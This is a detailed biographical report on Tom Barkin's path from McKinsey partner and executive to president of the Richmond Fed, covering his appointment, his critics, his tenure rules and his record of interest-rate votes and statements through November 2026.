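# Tom Barkin: career from McKinsey partner to president of the Richmond Fed

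## Education and thirty years at McKinsey: biographies and his own account

Thomas I. (Tom) Barkin is president and chief executive of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank. He took office in January 2018 and still held the post when he gave the speech *The Rooms Driving the Economy* (2026) in November 2026. Before joining the Fed, he spent thirty years at McKinsey & Company, a global management consulting firm, where he was chief financial officer and then chief risk officer. He is neither an academic economist nor a banker, which is unusual among the people who set US interest rates.

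### The Federal Reserve and its rate-setting committee

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States. It supervises banks and tries to keep both inflation and unemployment low. The US president appoints the seven members of its Board of Governors, in Washington, with the Senate's consent. The Fed also has twelve Reserve Banks around the country, each with its own president, staff and board of directors. A Reserve Bank moves payments between commercial banks, supervises banks in its territory and studies the local economy, but it does not serve ordinary customers. Richmond's territory, the Fifth District, covers Maryland, the District of Columbia, Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina and most of West Virginia.

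The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, which slows spending and eventually inflation; a lower rate does the opposite. At full strength, the committee has nineteen members, made up of the seven governors and the twelve Reserve Bank presidents. Only twelve vote in any given year: the governors, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven presidents, who take turns. Richmond's president votes every third year but attends and speaks in the other years too.

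### Tampa and Harvard

Barkin grew up in Tampa, Florida, and went to a public school there. He gave the fullest account of his early life in a June 2025 interview with Barry Ritholtz, host of *Masters in Business*, available in Bloomberg Radio's *Transcript*. He applied to a few southern universities and to Harvard, which "had a good name," and was somewhat surprised to get in.

Barkin planned to major in mathematics and then become a lawyer. His first year of mathematics went well, but in his second he took an algebra class that was more advanced than he expected and unlike any algebra he knew. By his account, half of his classmates had been on the US national mathematics team. He was also taking introductory economics and liked how it combined history, politics and mathematics, so he changed his major. He received his bachelor's degree in economics in 1983.

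Barkin still planned on law, but several of his roommates were applying to business school, and he thought a business degree would be a way to get a master's in something close to economics. He got into both schools and took Harvard's combined program, which consisted of a year of law, a year of business, and two years of both. He finished in 1987 with a law degree and an MBA. After seeing the two professions side by side, he chose business because he found it "much more vibrant."

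Barkin's three degrees are beyond dispute, since every official biography lists them and the four years from 1983 to 1987 match the length of the combined program. The story around them comes from his own memory, in his sixties, of being nineteen. Nothing contradicts it, but his claim that half the class were mathematics champions has probably become a little exaggerated with retelling.

### Consultant and office head

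McKinsey was Barkin's first job apart from summer work. He joined its Atlanta office of about 25 people, partly because the small size felt like a chance to build something. McKinsey's consultants work in teams on a client company's problem, such as its costs or organization, and recommend what to do. The partners bring in clients, own the firm and share its profits. Barkin became a senior partner.

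His clients were financial institutions and travel and transportation companies, according to Fox Business' *Richmond Fed Picks McKinsey Executive Thomas Barkin as President*, a Dow Jones report from December 2017. The description seems to have come from McKinsey, since Business Insider's *Richmond Fed names McKinsey's Thomas Barkin as its next president* quotes the phrase "helping financial institutions" from his biography at the firm. Neither article names a client. Consultants normally keep their client lists confidential, so the public record is thinnest on the work he did for most of his career.

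In 1999 he began to lead the Atlanta office, which grew into a group of southern offices covering a territory from Texas to Virginia. He guesses from memory that the group had 60 to 80 partners and several hundred associates. An office head is responsible for the whole group's revenue, costs and hiring as well as for his own clients. Barkin told Bloomberg Radio that the period after the attacks of September 11, 2001 was very difficult for the business, but that his office came through it "quite nicely" and colleagues concluded he could manage a bottom line. Virginia Business' *A businessman's perspective* (2018), published a few months after he moved to the Richmond Fed, noted that his McKinsey territory had included much of the Richmond Fed's Fifth District.

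### Finance chief and risk chief

Barkin says his record in the south got him the next job. McKinsey chose a new managing partner around the time of the financial crisis and asked Barkin to become chief financial officer and help steer the firm through it. He held the post from 2009 to 2015, according to Bloomberg's *Richmond Fed Names McKinsey's Thomas Barkin as Its President* (2017).

The job differs from that of a finance chief at a listed company, who spends much of the year on investors and published results. A partnership has no outside shareholders. Its money comes from fees and the partners' own capital, and somebody has to decide how much cash the firm should hold, what each office may spend, and how much of the year's profit the partners can take home. Those decisions get awkward in a recession, when clients cancel work, salaries still fall due, and the finance chief wants to hold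 back income from his fellow owners. Barkin is pleased with how McKinsey got through the crisis, though he gave Ritholtz no figures. He said that trying to "take a partnership and influence it to become better" was a challenge and a lot of fun.

He then became chief risk officer, a job that deals with harm that does not show up in a budget, such as lawsuits, data theft, or a business partner whose conduct damages the firm's name. Consultants hold confidential plans from many companies, some of which compete with one another, so a break-in to their computers could be ruinous. Barkin describes the work as trying to "institutionalize some risk processes," including much of the firm's defense against cyberattacks. This means requiring everyone to carry out checks that had depended on a partner's good judgment. He also says he oversaw technology at McKinsey, but does not specify in which post.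 Throughout these years he was a senior manager with seats on the firm's board and operating committee.

McKinsey's response to a corporate scandal in South Africa shows Barkin's role as Global Chief Risk Officer more concretely than any biography does. The firm had advised Eskom, the state-owned power company, and for several months had worked alongside Trillian, a local firm linked to the Gupta family, whose ties to President Jacob Zuma were at the center of a corruption affair. McKinsey's general counsel, Jean Molino, led an internal investigation that collected 2.4 million emails and conducted more than 60 interviews. McKinsey published the findings on October 17, 2017, with a statement from Barkin (McKinsey 2017). He said that the firm had not been careful enough about its associates and should have finished its due diligence on Trillian's ownership and record before working with it.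 He apologized to the people of South Africa but rejected any suggestion that McKinsey had taken part in bribery or corruption in that work.

The firm then asked him to oversee changes at its South African office, including stronger finance, legal and compliance teams and stricter controls on work for state-owned companies. He could have done this for at most eleven weeks before he left for Richmond. That December, Bloomberg reported that nobody had accused Barkin himself of any role in the matter.

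In July 2018, after Barkin had left, McKinsey apologized again, admitted that it had overcharged Eskom and had been slow to own up, and agreed to repay almost 1 billion rand (about $74 million), according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey Apologizes for Overcharging South African Power Utility* (2018). McKinsey says that in December 2024 it reached a resolution with US and South African prosecutors over its work from 2012 to 2016 for Eskom and another state company, Transnet. The evidence of Barkin's own part is limited to the apology, his denial on the firm's behalf and the oversight assignment.

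Even less is known about any role Barkin had in McKinsey's work with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. *The Other Ethics Issues At The Fed Regional Banks* (2021), from the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, argued that disclosures about possible conflicts of interest would have been part of a risk chief's job. This argument is based on his job title. According to the summary in ABI's *Fed Ethics Questions Spread to Barkin on McKinsey's Opioid Role*, Bloomberg News followed up and found no evidence that Barkin was directly involved in the Purdue work, and he declined to answer detailed questions about what role his posts gave him in supervising it.

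### On the board of the Atlanta Fed

Barkin was active in Atlanta's civic life, with roles at organizations including the chamber of commerce, Emory University and the Woodruff Arts Center. Through this work he met Dennis Lockhart, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, who invited him to join its board. Lockhart could not appoint him directly, because a Reserve Bank's president does not choose its directors. Commercial banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System elect six of the nine, and the Board of Governors appoints the other three and picks the chairman from among them. Directors oversee how the bank is run and report on conditions in their own industries, but they have no seat on the FOMC.

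He served as a director from 2009 to 2014 and was chairman in 2013 and 2014, according to his biography on the Federal Reserve Board's website. He became a director the same year he became McKinsey's finance chief, and held both positions for most of the recovery from the financial crisis.

In the 2025 interview, Barkin gave his dates as a director once as 2009 to 2014 and once as 2009 to 2015. The second time, he joked that interest rates did not change once in all that time. This supports the earlier end date, because the FOMC cut its target to nearly zero in December 2008 and first raised it in December 2015, when a director serving through the end of that year would still have been in office. Directors' terms expire on December 31, so someone whose term ended on the last day of 2014 could easily say "to 15" in conversation.

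Barkin credits these years with reviving his student interest in economics, using the word "reawakened" with both Virginia Business in 2018 and Ritholtz in 2025. The two accounts are consistent, but both come from him. Lockhart remembered him as an "even-handed, calm and very thoughtful" director. Lockhart was hardly neutral, however, since he had brought Barkin onto the board and later encouraged him to pursue the Richmond job.

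### Where the biographies disagree

Barkin was McKinsey's chief financial officer before he became its chief risk officer. Ritholtz reversed the order when introducing him as a guest, but Barkin put the finance job first a few minutes later, as Dow Jones had in 2017. McKinsey's Eskom statement shows him in the risk post less than three months before he left the firm, and ABA Banking Journal's *McKinsey Leader Picked to Lead Richmond Fed* (2017) also called him its current chief risk officer.

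Barkin says he spent three years on risk. If he gave up the finance post in 2015 and left McKinsey at the end of 2017, he spent between two and three years on it, depending on the month he left the finance post. "Three years" is either a fair rounding or a count of calendar years.

Several biographies omit the risk post. The Board of Governors lists it, as does Federal Reserve History's *Tom Barkin*, which the Richmond Fed wrote and last updated in September 2021. But the Richmond Fed's own website mentions only the finance job. An older page there, *Management Committee*, includes his service on the Atlanta Fed's board, while the current biography, also titled *Tom Barkin*, omits that too. Emory University's trustee page, *Thomas I. Barkin*, does not list the risk post either.

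None of these pages explains the omission, which may have no particular reason behind it. The finance job lasted at least twice as long, and it is the title business readers recognize. In September 2026, *Fed's Tom Barkin, a former McKinsey CFO, says the 'AI Apocalypse' hasn't* (Estrada, 2026) still identified him by it in the headline. Still, anyone who relies on the current official page will miss his last job at McKinsey and his six years as a director within the Fed. Institutions generally write short biographies like these from what the subject supplies, so several that agree may amount to a single source. The press reports and the Eskom statement from 2017 are better evidence for his last McKinsey years because they described a post he still held.

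Barkin told Virginia Business that McKinsey partners must retire at 60 and that he had already signed his retirement papers when a recruiter called about Richmond. He was 56 when the bank chose him, so the rule did not yet require him to leave, though it may well have shaped his plans. The Board of Governors' biography says he started the new job on January 1, 2018, while the one on Federal Reserve History says January 2. The later date is probably when he first came to work, since New Year's Day is a bank holiday.

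## The 2017 appointment and the job: press reports and critics

### Lacker's resignation

Jeffrey Lacker, an economist who had led the Richmond Fed since August 2004, announced in January 2017 that he would retire in October. He instead resigned on April 4 and admitted that he had played a part in a 2012 leak of confidential Fed information.

On October 2 of that year, Lacker had spoken to an analyst from Medley Global Advisors, a market intelligence firm. The Fed was preparing a large program of bond purchases, and traders could profit from knowing its plans early. According to Virginia Business' *Richmond Fed president resigns* (2017), Lacker said the analyst brought up a confidential detail about a policy option. He said he should have declined to comment but let the interview continue, which the analyst could have taken as confirmation. Medley published the detail the next day, one day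 before the Fed released the minutes of its September meeting. The leak led to a criminal investigation, according to Fortune's *Richmond Fed’s Jeffrey Lacker Is Resigning Over Leaks With Medley Analyst* (2017). Lacker conceded that he had not told investigators everything about the call until 2015. His lawyer said that the investigations were over and that there would be no charges.

Mark Mullinix, the bank's first vice president, served as interim president until the end of the year and represented Richmond on the FOMC. The search for a new president had already begun in January because Lacker planned to retire, but the scandal gave critics of the way the Fed chooses its presidents a new argument.

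### How a Reserve Bank chooses its president

Six of a Reserve Bank's nine directors, those in Classes B and C, represent the public and choose the bank's president. The three Class A directors represent the commercial banks that elect them, and Congress excluded them from the process after the financial crisis. Murphy (2022), in *The Reserve Bank Presidential Search*, attributes the exclusion to their connection to financial institutions.

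These directors form a search committee, which hires a recruitment firm to find candidates inside and outside the Fed. During the search, the committee's chair meets regularly with the governor who heads the Board's Committee on Federal Reserve Bank Affairs. In 2017 that was Jerome Powell. The committee interviews candidates and sends a list of finalists to Washington, and the governors interview all of them. The directors then appoint one, subject to the Board's approval.

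The Federal Reserve says the directors look for a president who can guide the bank's economic research, contribute to FOMC discussions, explain monetary policy clearly, run the bank, oversee supervision and help with work that all the Reserve Banks share. It does not list an economics degree among the qualities they look for.

Fed governors are chosen much more publicly than Reserve Bank presidents, because senators question them at a hearing before the Senate votes. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* points out that neither the US president nor the Senate has any say over Reserve Bank presidents. In late 2017, Powell, whom President Trump had nominated to chair the Fed, testified at his hearing a week before the Richmond Fed named Barkin. Barkin's interviews took place in private, and the Board's spokeswoman declined to comment on his appointment.

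### The search and Barkin's account of it

The search lasted from January to December 4, 2017, when the bank announced its choice. Jean Yung, a reporter for the financial news service MNI, wrote that the bank had considered more than 700 candidates. Margaret Lewis, who chaired both the bank's board and its search committee, gave figures for the later stages in a November letter to Powell, which Bloomberg News obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Bloomberg's *Richmond Fed's Extra Diversity Push Falls Short in Top Job Hunt*, the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles interviewed 59 people and considered 19 of them "high potential contenders." The committee then interviewed 14, including four women.

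Barkin had not been looking for the job. He was already leaving McKinsey when the headhunter called. He told Bloomberg Radio that he asked Lockhart, the former Atlanta Fed president, whether the idea made sense, and that Lockhart encouraged him. Barkin said it would have been "pretty arrogant" to put himself forward unprompted. He estimated that about two-thirds of the people at an FOMC meeting are academic economists, while he had taken four years of economics some 35 years earlier.

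Once he was in the selection process, Barkin had to work out what he could offer such a group. He settled on his knowledge of how businesses make decisions, which he thought few other members had. "I guess I convinced the board of that as well," he said. He was looking back after seven years in the post, but Lewis had praised his "unique insights on many industries" when the bank announced the appointment, so the argument does seem to have mattered to the directors.

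### The critics and the bank's replies

Criticism of the search began well before Barkin was publicly known as a candidate. On January 31, 2017, 22 House Democrats, led by Maxine Waters and John Conyers, urged the Fed to recruit from a diverse pool, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House Dems Seek Diverse Candidate Pool for Richmond Fed Chief* (2017). Vote Smart has the full text of their letter to Lewis and Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed. They wrote that only two of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents were women, all but one were white, and no African American or Latino had ever held the post. They argued that this affected policy. Black unemployment had passed 15 percent during the financial crisis, yet they found no discussion in the FOMC's transcripts of how unemployment was affecting African Americans. They asked, among other things, how the bank had picked its search firm and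 what would stop the process from favoring insiders.

Waters and seven colleagues wrote again in April, after Lacker resigned. By then the Atlanta Fed had named Raphael Bostic as the first Black president of a Reserve Bank, and the lawmakers focused on occupation, asking for candidates from labor, community and academic backgrounds, according to The Hill's *House Dems ask Fed to consider diverse candidates to fill Richmond vacancy*. By their count, 39 percent of Reserve Bank directors came from finance, 42 percent from other business and 4 percent from labor. They also noted that a quarter of the sitting presidents had worked for Goldman Sachs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats push to keep Goldman Sachs away from open Fed seat*.

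The choice of a white management consultant therefore disappointed people who had spent most of a year asking for a different kind of president. The most vocal critic was Fed Up, a coalition of community groups and labor unions that wanted low interest rates and full employment. In the Center for Popular Democracy's *Fed Up Blasts Process, Outcome of Richmond Federal Reserve Presidential Appointment* (2017), Fed Up's co-director, Shawn Sebastian, complained that the Richmond Fed had never had a woman or a person of color as president and that its directors had ignored more than 14,000 petition signers.

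Lewis replied that Barkin had "a legacy of promoting diversity and inclusion" and a record of hiring and keeping a diverse workforce. This didn't address the critics' question, which was about who would run the bank rather than how. She had been franker in her letter to Powell before the announcement, writing that the committee had consulted organizations that work on diversity but that these efforts had "yielded minimal direct results." She still thought they had been essential to a thorough search.

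Julia Coronado, founder of the economics advisory firm MacroPolicy Perspectives, added that Barkin did not seem to meet the bank's own criteria. The bank had said it wanted diverse candidates with strong backgrounds in economics, finance and information technology. She had a point about economics, since his training in the subject ended with a bachelor's degree. Her case is weaker on finance and technology, because he had been McKinsey's finance chief for six years and had led technology work there. Lewis emphasized his technology experience, calling it "critical" because Richmond is responsible for national technology work for the whole Federal Reserve. She also credited him with "research-based thought leadership," which was generous, since he had published nothing that showed his views on inflation or interest rates.

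Fed Up also objected to Barkin's ties to finance. Sebastian called him "a financial industry adviser" who would probably put investors ahead of workers, and said he appeared to have a history of making big airlines and financial firms even bigger. Barkin did advise companies in both industries, but Sebastian named no client or merger. Sebastian also said, imprecisely, that Lacker had leaked to a hedge fund. By Lacker's own account, he had failed to end a conversation with an analyst at a research firm.

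Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a narrower complaint. He told Bloomberg that Reserve Banks kept choosing "members of their own or each other's boards of directors" when the Fed needed fresh thinking. Barkin had chaired the Atlanta Fed's board, and two years earlier the Philadelphia Fed had picked Patrick Harker, one of its own directors, who had served on the search committee. Lewis listed Barkin's "understanding of the Federal Reserve System" among the reasons for choosing him.

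Barkin was nevertheless an outsider in Richmond. The Dow Jones report on Fox Business, by two Wall Street Journal reporters, described him as the first leader since the bank's founding in 1914 who had not worked there. This cannot be literally true, because George Seay took charge when the bank was new and could not have worked there before. It is harder to confirm whether the claim holds for everyone after Seay, because St. Louis Fed's *Presidents of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond* lists the titles and dates of all the bank's heads but not their earlier jobs. The list does explain why the directors called Barkin the eighth president. They counted Seay, whose title was governor, and left out Mullinix.

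There was also a dispute about secrecy. That November, eleven local elected officials from the district called for a transparent process in an open letter, according to Center for Popular Democracy's *Elected Officials Throughout Richmond Federal Reserve District Urge A Transparent Richmond Fed* (2017). After the announcement, Sebastian said the search had dragged on for months "without any updates or information," and he compared it unfavorably with Atlanta's. Murphy, writing in the Richmond Fed's own magazine five years later, says the search committee kept Congress updated. Both may be correct, since updating Congress does not inform the public. The House Democrats themselves had commended Lewis in January for letting anyone apply through the bank's website. Reserve Banks also have a practical reason for some secrecy, because people with senior jobs elsewhere may not apply if their employers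 could find out. Even so, the public learned the number of finalists only because a news organization requested the records.

Barkin's views on monetary policy were "not widely known," according to Reuters' *Richmond Fed chooses Thomas Barkin president* (2017), although he would be voting on interest rates within weeks of starting. Richmond's recent presidents had been hawks, meaning that they tended to favor higher rates to hold down inflation. The Dow Jones reporters found only two political donations by Barkin in 15 years, both to Democrats, which gave little indication of his views on interest rates. Barkin promised only to learn about the district and bring what he heard into his policy decisions.

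### The job beyond interest rates

A Reserve Bank president is also the chief executive of a large organization. Barkin is responsible for bank supervision, payment services and oversight of the information technology organization that serves the whole Federal Reserve System. His authority over supervision is limited because the Board of Governors holds the legal power and delegates it to the Reserve Banks, so a president's task is to make sure the Reserve Bank's examiners do the work properly.

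The technology role is less usual, because it reaches well beyond the Fifth District. Barkin also chairs the committee that oversees payments across the Reserve Banks. He calls payments "the one business the Federal Reserve runs," and says he uses his business skills in technology, payments and managing staff.

It is hard to tell how well he has done this work. In the 2025 interview, he said of the technology operation that "we've done a great job," but he gave no figures for costs, failures or delays. His own contribution is also hard to isolate, because he took over a program that the Richmond Fed's directors thought was going well. In their message in the bank's 2017 annual report, they were already pleased with progress on the national technology plan, cybersecurity and control of spending in the year before he arrived.

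### Reappointment and the tenure limit

The closest thing to an outside verdict on Barkin is the Board of Governors' approval of his reappointments. All Reserve Bank presidents serve five-year terms that end on the last day of February in years ending in 1 or 6. A president who arrives partway through a term serves only the remainder (Federal Reserve, *What is the process for reappointing Reserve Bank presidents?*), so Barkin's first term lasted just over three years. On January 21, 2021, the Board approved him for a full term starting March 1 (Federal Reserve, 2021). On December 11, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced his reappointment for another term starting March 1, 2026.

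The second review took about a year. Each bank's directors consulted civic and industry leaders and assessed their president's contact with the district, management of the bank and contribution to the Federal Reserve System as a whole. The last criterion would cover Barkin's work on technology and payments. But the Board published no assessment of any individual, and on both occasions it approved every president who was up for reappointment. Barkin's two reappointments therefore show little more than that the directors and governors were content to keep him.

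The 2025 vote drew unusual attention because the Trump administration had been scrutinizing the regional presidents, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Reserve unanimously approves reappointment of regional bank presidents* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just suggested that the Board reject any president who had not lived in the district for the previous three years, Banking Dive reported. That rule would probably have disqualified Barkin in 2017, when he worked in Atlanta, outside the Richmond district.

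His current term runs until February 28, 2031, but he cannot serve all of it. Presidents must normally retire at 65. Directors may let someone first appointed after 55 stay for up to ten years or until 75, whichever comes first, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Reserve Bank President Searches and Reappointments*. Barkin was 56 when the bank announced his appointment on December 4, 2017, so he had turned 65 by early December 2026 at the latest and now depends on that exception. His directors presumably agreed to it when they reappointed him, though the Board did not mention it in its announcement.

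Brookings lists January 2028 as the date by which Barkin must leave, because ten years from January 1, 2018 end on December 31, 2027. The same article is wrong that the Board renewed the presidents' terms "through 2036," since a five-year term that began in March 2026 ends in February 2031. Barkin will have to leave more than three years before the new term ends, earlier than any other current Reserve Bank president with a fixed departure date.

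## Interest-rate votes in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and the 2027 vote: the official record

Barkin has had a vote on interest rates in three of his nine years at the Richmond Fed. He voted with the majority at all 24 scheduled meetings in those years and has never dissented.

### One vote among three banks

The Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* divides the eleven Reserve Banks outside New York into four groups, each with one vote a year. Richmond shares its vote with Boston and Philadelphia, so Barkin votes every third year. Cleveland and Chicago form their own group and alternate. The arrangement dates from 1942 and still reflects which cities were large then, according to Marketplace (2019). Ann Owen, a former Fed economist, told the program that regional presidents would "dominate the FOMC" if they all voted every year, because they outnumber the governors.

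Strictly speaking, only the twelve voters are members of the committee. Barkin, like most people, used the word more loosely when he explained the system to the Economic Club (2024), counting 19 members. The Fed's minutes call the voters "members" and everyone at the table "participants," a distinction that matters when working out who objected to a decision.

Besides joining the debate, a president without a vote submits forecasts for the economy and interest rates, which the Fed publishes four times a year without names. The Federal Reserve's January 2019 transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee*, shows that these presidents can also be asked to register their support. Before the members voted on an updated statement of long-run goals, Powell asked all participants for a show of hands so that the minutes could report "the strength of support for the statement." Barkin attended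 without a vote, and nobody opposed the statement.

Non-voters can also stand in for absent colleagues. In Barkin's group, the president who votes next year is the alternate for the one voting now, which made him Philadelphia's alternate in 2020, 2023 and 2026. Econoday's *Shape of the FOMC in 2026* lists him in that role, although it names Patrick Harker as Philadelphia's president when Anna Paulson already held the post. Harker voted at every scheduled meeting in 2020 and 2023, so Barkin did not vote in either year. There is no sign that he has voted in 2026. In October, a Reuters report by Schneider (2026), *Fed's Barkin says US central bank's direction 'straightforward,' the question is pace*, described him as "not a voter this year," but that refers to the rotation and does not by itself rule out his having filled in at a single meeting.

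### The first meeting

Barkin's first FOMC meeting was on January 30 and 31, 2018. He later told an audience in Wilmington, North Carolina, that he had needed to "talk in the language of those people," meaning the economists and bankers on the committee. He went home and, by his own count, read more than 7,000 pages of macroeconomic theory, WilmingtonBiz reported. He said the Richmond Fed's economists had also been "working very hard" to prepare him.

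After the debate, the secretary calls the voters in alphabetical order, and Barkin is one of the first. He told Virginia Business that it sounded "a little corny," but he "actually felt something" when he cast his first two votes.

Barkin's vote counted for more than one in twelve in 2018 because several seats on the Board of Governors were empty. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2018) list nine voters in January and eight in May. At the January meeting, Janet Yellen's last as chair, the committee voted unanimously to leave the target range at 1.25 to 1.50 percent. Central Banking's *Rates on hold after Yellen's final FOMC meeting* notes that Charles Evans and Neel Kashkari, the two presidents who dissented in December 2017, had since rotated off the committee, which helped make the January vote unanimous.

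### Three voting years

The table lists the changes to interest rates and to bond purchases or holdings that Barkin voted on. He voted for all of them. At the other meetings in those years, he voted to leave policy unchanged.

| Meeting | Decision | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Raise range to 1.50–1.75% | None |
| June 2018 | Raise range to 1.75–2.00% | None |
| September 2018 | Raise range to 2.00–2.25% | None |
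| December 2018 | Raise range to 2.25–2.50% | None |
| November 2021 | Begin reducing monthly bond purchases, by $15 billion each month | None |
| December 2021 | Double the pace of reduction to $30 billion each month | None |
| May 2024 | Shrink the Fed's bond holdings more slowly | None |
| September 2024 | Cut range to 4.75–5.00% | Michelle Bowman wanted a smaller cut |
| November 2024 | Cut range to 4.50–4.75% | None |
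| December 2024 | Cut range to 4.25–4.50% | Beth Hammack wanted no cut |

The committee raised rates four times in 2018 to return them gradually to normal before inflation could become a problem. Rates were still low after the long recovery from the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve (2018) said in January that inflation was still below 2 percent while the labor market continued to strengthen. Inflation reached the 2 percent target in March, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Publishes Transcripts for 2018, a Year of Political Pressure*, and unemployment fell from 4.1 percent early in the year to 3.7 percent by November.

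The December increase was the most doubtful of the four. Stock markets had been falling, and officials were worried about trade tensions and global growth, according to Crutsinger (2019), in *Federal Reserve minutes reveal worries over economic risks*. The vote was still unanimous. The committee did not raise rates again for more than three years, and it cut them three times in 2019, when Barkin had no vote.

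The target range stayed between zero and 0.25 percent throughout 2021, and the committee's main decision was when to slow its bond purchases. It was buying $120 billion of government and mortgage bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates. Unemployment fell from 6.7 percent at the end of 2020 to 4.2 percent by November 2021, while annual consumer price inflation rose from 1.4 to 6.8 percent.

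Barkin, like most of the committee, did not foresee how far prices would rise in 2021. MNI's *Fed's Barkin Sees 'Powerful' Disinflation Forces* reports that, as the vaccines set off an economic boom, he said the economy still had plenty of slack and long-term inflation expectations were stable. He also said businesses were reluctant to let short-term supply problems change their long-term prices. The committee did not begin to reduce its asset purchases until November. Nobody dissented in favor of moving sooner, so the votes show no disagreement over the Fed's largest forecasting error in decades.

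By 2024 the Fed was considering when to start cutting rates from a target range of 5.25 to 5.50 percent. In February, Barkin told the Economic Club of New York (2024) that inflation was down to 2.6 percent and called the recent data "remarkable." But in May, according to Gibson in *Fed's Barkin*, he thought rates were restrictive enough but had not yet seen evidence that inflation was on track, and he saw more inflation as the larger risk.

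Unemployment then rose from 3.7 percent in January to 4.3 percent in July, and in September the committee cut rates by half a percentage point, twice the usual amount. Bowman wanted a quarter-point cut and became the first governor to dissent since 2005. In December, Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, voted against any cut. Barkin voted with the majority both times, while the two dissenters wanted higher rates. Based on those votes, he looks relaxed about inflation, which is hard to reconcile with what he had been saying in May.

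### What the votes leave out

Before Barkin had cast a vote, the bank UBS placed him among the committee's hawks. ForexLive's *Federal Open Market Committee meet January 30 and 31* (2018) reproduced the guide, in which UBS conceded that he had "no track record to judge" and relied on Richmond's traditional views. His predecessor, Lacker, had dissented at all eight meetings in 2012. Barkin's record shows that he did not continue the habit of dissenting, but not whether he shared any of Richmond's traditional views.

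Committee members vote yes or no on a single proposal. In September 2024, a member who thought a half-point cut was right would have voted yes, as would one who preferred a quarter point but could accept more. A president can also argue for a change in the committee's statement, get it, and then vote for the decision. Members dissent when they have lost the argument and still want to record their objection publicly.

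The minutes record some of the disagreement but don't identify who held which view. In December 2018, a few officials favored no increase, according to ForexLive's *Minutes of the December 18-19, 2018 FOMC meeting*. The minutes call them "participants," so they could all have been presidents without a vote. The unanimous result therefore doesn't establish whether any voter had unexpressed doubts.

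Many of the Fed's biggest decisions also fell outside Barkin's voting years. He had no vote on the emergency cuts of March 2020 or on the rate increases totaling more than five percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023, the Fed's fastest tightening in four decades. His votes include four increases, all in 2018, and three cuts, all in 2024, so they don't show how he responded to the worst inflation of his career.

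Full transcripts are the best remedy because they name the speaker behind every argument. The Fed releases them after about five years, and those for 2018 came out on January 12, 2024. That day, Derby (2024) used them in *Fed debated in 2018 whether to accelerate updates of economic forecasts* to show that some of the Fed's most prominent officials had wanted to update their forecasts more often, though the Fed did not adopt the idea. Of Barkin's three voting years, only 2018 has public transcripts. On the usual schedule, the transcripts for 2021 are due in early 2027 and those for 2024 in early 2030.

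Barkin's public remarks from 2018 give little insight into his votes. In March, a few days after voting for his first increase, he told Virginia Business that the committee was still deciding how far and how fast to go. On August 8, a week after a meeting that left rates unchanged, Barkin (2018) raised the same two questions in a speech and answered, "I'm not going to tell you." He said inflation was low because large retailers, online price comparison and cheap imports made it hard for firms to pass on higher costs, and because people expected the Fed to keep inflation under control. But he would not say what this meant for rates, and the committee raised them the following month with his vote.

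When Barkin did give an answer, it could be the committee's own. At the January 2019 meeting, Lorie Logan, then a senior official in the Fed's market operations, reported that investors expected fewer rate increases. Several of those surveyed attributed the change to Fed officials' talk of a "patient" approach. About fifteen months into his job, Barkin told the Wilmington audience, "We are going to be patient." He may well have fully agreed with the policy, but repeating the committee's language is no better evidence of his own views than a yes vote.

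### From insurance cuts to rate increases in 2026

Barkin has said more about his own position in 2026, when he has no vote. In the Richmond Fed's *U.S. Economy* (2026), a speech he gave on February 3, he described the previous year and a half's 175 basis points of cuts as "insurance to support the labor market." He had voted for 100 of them. Inflation was 2.8 percent and unemployment 4.4 percent. "So far, so good," he said, though he added that he took seriously the Fed's long failure to reach its inflation target.

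By August, investors expected the Fed's next move to be a rate increase. Barkin told the Greenville Chamber of Commerce on August 13 that it was an "open question" whether the Fed would have to raise rates or whether inflation was already on its way down, Schneider reported. He thought much of the inflation came from shocks that should pass, including tariffs and oil prices. He said many people believed rates were already high enough to bring inflation back to target, though he did not explicitly say he agreed. But he also noted that inflation had been above target since 2021, and said the Fed might have to act if firms and households came to expect more of it.

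The committee raised the range by a quarter point in September, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, its only increase of 2026 so far. About a week later, The Business Index's *Fed's Barkin says Inflation isn't passing* (2026) reported that Barkin now saw the tariff and energy shocks as persistent and that one increase might not be enough. He had explained the reasons for an increase only six weeks earlier and now gave them more weight, so the newsletter overstated the change when it called him "the Fed's most patient voice" and said he had run out of patience.

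On October 28, the committee left rates unchanged by a vote of 10 to 2. Two days later Barkin said in a radio interview that "the direction of travel is pretty straightforward," with inflation high, demand solid and unemployment fairly low. Only the pace of further increases was in question. He supported raising rates gradually, which he said makes sense when "you're not much behind the curve" and want time to learn.

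His view of the current level of rates had also changed. In a CNBC interview on November 5, he called it close to neutral, meaning that it neither slows nor stimulates the economy, and said strong consumption might mean that policy was "a little bit accommodative," according to EconoTimes' *Barkin Expects Further Fed Rate Increases as Inflation Stays a Concern* (2026). Policy could be looser even after an increase because inflation had risen faster than rates. In February, the middle of the target range was about 0.8 percentage points above the latest inflation figure. With inflation at 3.6 percent in September, the gap was about 0.3 points even after the increase. By this simple measure, the interest rate after inflation, which is the rate that matters to borrowers, had fallen.

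In a speech in Greer, South Carolina, on November 9, Barkin again called the direction "relatively straightforward" but said it was wise to "move policy with care" because demand could still weaken. He told reporters the same day that he had no view yet on the December decision and wanted more data on inflation and jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Barkin Seeks More Inflation and Jobs Data Before December Fed Call* (2026). A few days earlier, market pricing implied a chance of more than 80 percent that rates would increase. The committee meets on December 8 and 9, 2026, and has not yet announced its decision.

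Barkin's position is clearer from these statements than from his votes. He now wants rates to rise, but slowly, and he was not among the first to call for increases. In February, August and October, he made the same argument, that high inflation now makes firms more willing to raise prices later. He first gave this as a reason not to be complacent, and by the fall as a reason to act.

### The 2027 vote

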